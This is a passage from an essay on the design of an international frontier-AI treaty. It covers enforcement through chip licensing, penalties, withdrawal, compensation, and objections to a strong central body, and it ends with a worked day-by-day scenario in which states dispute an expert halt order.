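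If A and B had to stay stopped forever after C broke the treaty, C could benefit from its breach indefinitely, and few governments would sign. A compromise would bind A and B for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while they put pressure on C. That would use up about half of the American lead as Scher and colleagues estimate it, which is a real sacrifice, but it would give the pressure some time to work.

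The treaty can also give A and B duties that take effect if C refuses, such as paying C's share of the inspection costs, cutting off C's chip supply and warning other states about what C is building.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves a gap in enforcement because no particular state has to act when another breaks the rules. The other members may impose sanctions or take stronger action, and they must not hinder reasonable measures, but each could wait for another to act first. Responsibility for funding is clearer, since the Council's members, initially the United States and China, pay the whole regular budget.

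### Making refusal costly

In the original game between A and B, a penalty of more than 2 made restraint the best choice, assuming that a state that raced was certain to be penalized. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if they catch a tenth, it has to exceed 20. Weak inspections therefore require penalties so severe that other states may hesitate to impose them.

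Penalties that depend on a vote are also unreliable. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council can call for sanctions or make a state give up its AI hardware, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. An automatic penalty would be better. Scher and colleagues mention chips that work only while several governments keep renewing their licences, though they leave this out of their draft. If C broke the treaty, the others would not renew its licences. But A might refuse to renew B's licences just to weaken a competitor, so the treaty should require renewal unless the experts have found a breach.

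Bayer agrees that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls something that others need. Her best example is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and can in effect cut off those who break its rules. She doubts that computing power, data or algorithms could serve the same purpose, because developers can create, steal or copy them. This is true of data and algorithms, but advanced chips are much harder to copy, at least for now.

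Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let any member sabotage or bomb another state's AI facilities as a last resort. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it needs consensus, the United States or China could veto criticism of its own attack. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter mentions this right only "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. Treaty members also can't give themselves a right to attack states that never joined.

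Scher and colleagues reply that states will use force anyway if they feel sufficiently threatened, and that explicit rules would deter violations and limit abuse. The argument has some merit when the target is a small state. But the states most likely to break the rules have nuclear weapons, and an attack on their data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

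A state could also avoid penalties by leaving the treaty. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months, during which the departing state would have to destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over. A state that has decided to race is unlikely to give up its clusters first, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties North Korea faced after withdrawing didn't stop it. They also mention keeping key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it. That would deter withdrawal better, but the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to it.

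Their draft has no clause on compensation. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects would be a useful model, because it makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if that state was not at fault. An AI treaty could make states similarly liable for harm from training on their territory and have members cover whatever the treaty body can't pay. In D's case the shortfall was 350 million. If A, B and C hosted 50%, 30% and 20% of the members' AI chips and paid in proportion, they would owe 175, 105 and 70 million. Compensation would help after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but it would be of little use after a disaster that killed a large part of humanity.

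### Objections to a strong central body

The United States doesn't want a frontier AI treaty. On 19 November 2026, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and won't allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both powers, but even if they are right, the US government may see its interests differently. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The two governments have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it wasn't yet working.

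A strong body could also abuse its power. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a Brazilian university that trained a medium-sized model would usually need on-site approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. Governments would track AI researchers and could punish them for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates a risk of authoritarianism, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who wants no restrictions at all, but it doesn't show that two governments need so much control. A council with more members and courts open to researchers would be less dangerous.

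Experts could also make mistakes. A central body's mistake affects every member, whereas independent national regulators might make different mistakes. But when a single dangerous project is enough for a disaster, having several regulators can make one more likely. Suppose that A, B and C each host such a project, and that any regulator has a 10% chance of missing the danger in all the projects it reviews. One central regulator would fail 10% of the time. With three independent regulators, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. National regulators do better on false alarms, because a mistake by one of them stops training in only one country.

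Another objection is that international bodies are slow, as the UN was in its negotiations on cyber security. But states can negotiate a procedure slowly and still use it quickly, as the 12-hour rule for chemical weapons inspections shows. The treaty would be slow only if governments had to renegotiate its limits whenever the technology changed.

Critics of central control can instead propose that each state have a duty to pass similar laws on testing and reporting and enforce them itself. A columnist in The Indian Express prefers a layered system of this kind to a single treaty. National laws would bind developers, internationally agreed thresholds would trigger tests, and states would have to report incidents that cross borders. Only the most capable systems would need international inspectors.

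PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar idea from Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, could admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies met common standards, including independent audits. They wouldn't need American or Chinese permission, but they would have little influence over a government's military projects, or over a company that can afford to train a dangerous model without selling it abroad.

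Parallel duties are the better way to begin, because A can test models, collect incident reports and prepare a law whatever B and C do. They are less suited to a joint halt, because if B says its training is safe and A disagrees, each national regulator can only repeat its own government's view. Even if states handle most matters nationally, they could still need a common body to settle that dispute.

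### When one state disputes the finding and another keeps training

Suppose A, B and C have joined a treaty with the rules suggested above. A finding by the experts takes effect at once and stands unless all three governments reject it. A state can appeal to a second panel, which has 14 days to answer, but the state must stop training while it waits. The experts report that training in all three countries has crossed the limit without adequate safeguards. A stops training, B disputes the report, and C keeps training.

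| | Experts and inspectors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the report | Publish their evidence and reasons | Order a stop within two days | Order a stop within two days | Order a stop within two days |
| Day 2: B appeals, C continues | Convene the second panel and ask C for an explanation | Stay stopped | Stay stopped and give the panel its evidence | Stop, and explain within five days |
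| Day 7: C has given no good reason | Declare a breach | Cut off C's chips and cover its share of the costs | Do the same as A | Stop and admit inspectors |
| Day 16: the second panel upholds the report | Publish the ruling | Stay stopped | Accept the ruling | Stop |
| Day 97: C is still training | Report whether a longer halt by A and B would reduce the danger | Stay stopped if it would | Stay stopped if it would | Stop |

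B may believe that the experts are wrong, but it still has to stop before it appeals. Suppose a two-week stop costs B $1 billion, and continuing would cause an expected $100 billion of damage if the experts are right. B should then stop if there is more than a 1% chance that they are right. B should also be able to see all the evidence against it, because otherwise it could do little to challenge the decision on appeal.

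B's appeal doesn't release A. As long as inspectors can confirm that B has stopped, A has no reason to think its sacrifice is pointless. If B appealed but carried on training, B would be in the same position as C.

What C should do next depends on why it continued. If its government can't control a company, it has to say so and ask for help. If it disagrees with the experts, it can stop and appeal, as B did. If it simply wants to get ahead, it has no excuse. C can't veto the finding, because A supports it.

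If the second panel had sided with B on day 16, all three states could have resumed training. C would still have broken the treaty, because it was required to stop training during the appeal. Without that requirement, every state would have a reason to keep training and hope that another state's appeal succeeded.

If C is still training on day 97, 90 days after the experts declared a breach, whether A and B must stay stopped depends on the effect of their halt. They should continue it if resuming training would add to the danger, or if C is likely to give in soon. If their restraint protects nobody, the treaty releases them from the halt, but they must keep trying to bring C back. The experts might find it harder to judge the effect of the halt than to judge whether C breached the treaty, because they partly have to forecast C's politics.

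Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the outcome would depend on which countries B and C were. If C were a smaller state, the United States and China could together order an inspection and then call for sanctions. If C were the United States or China, it could veto both, and A could only do nothing or act alone, possibly by force. The draft is weakest in a dispute between its two leading members, which host most frontier training.

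The institution in the September call could bring the three governments together on day 0, but nobody has yet proposed what would happen after that. If the treaty were made by a coalition of democracies, C might never have had the chance to join. C would then have no duty to the others under the treaty, but it would still have a moral duty to stop if A and B stopped.
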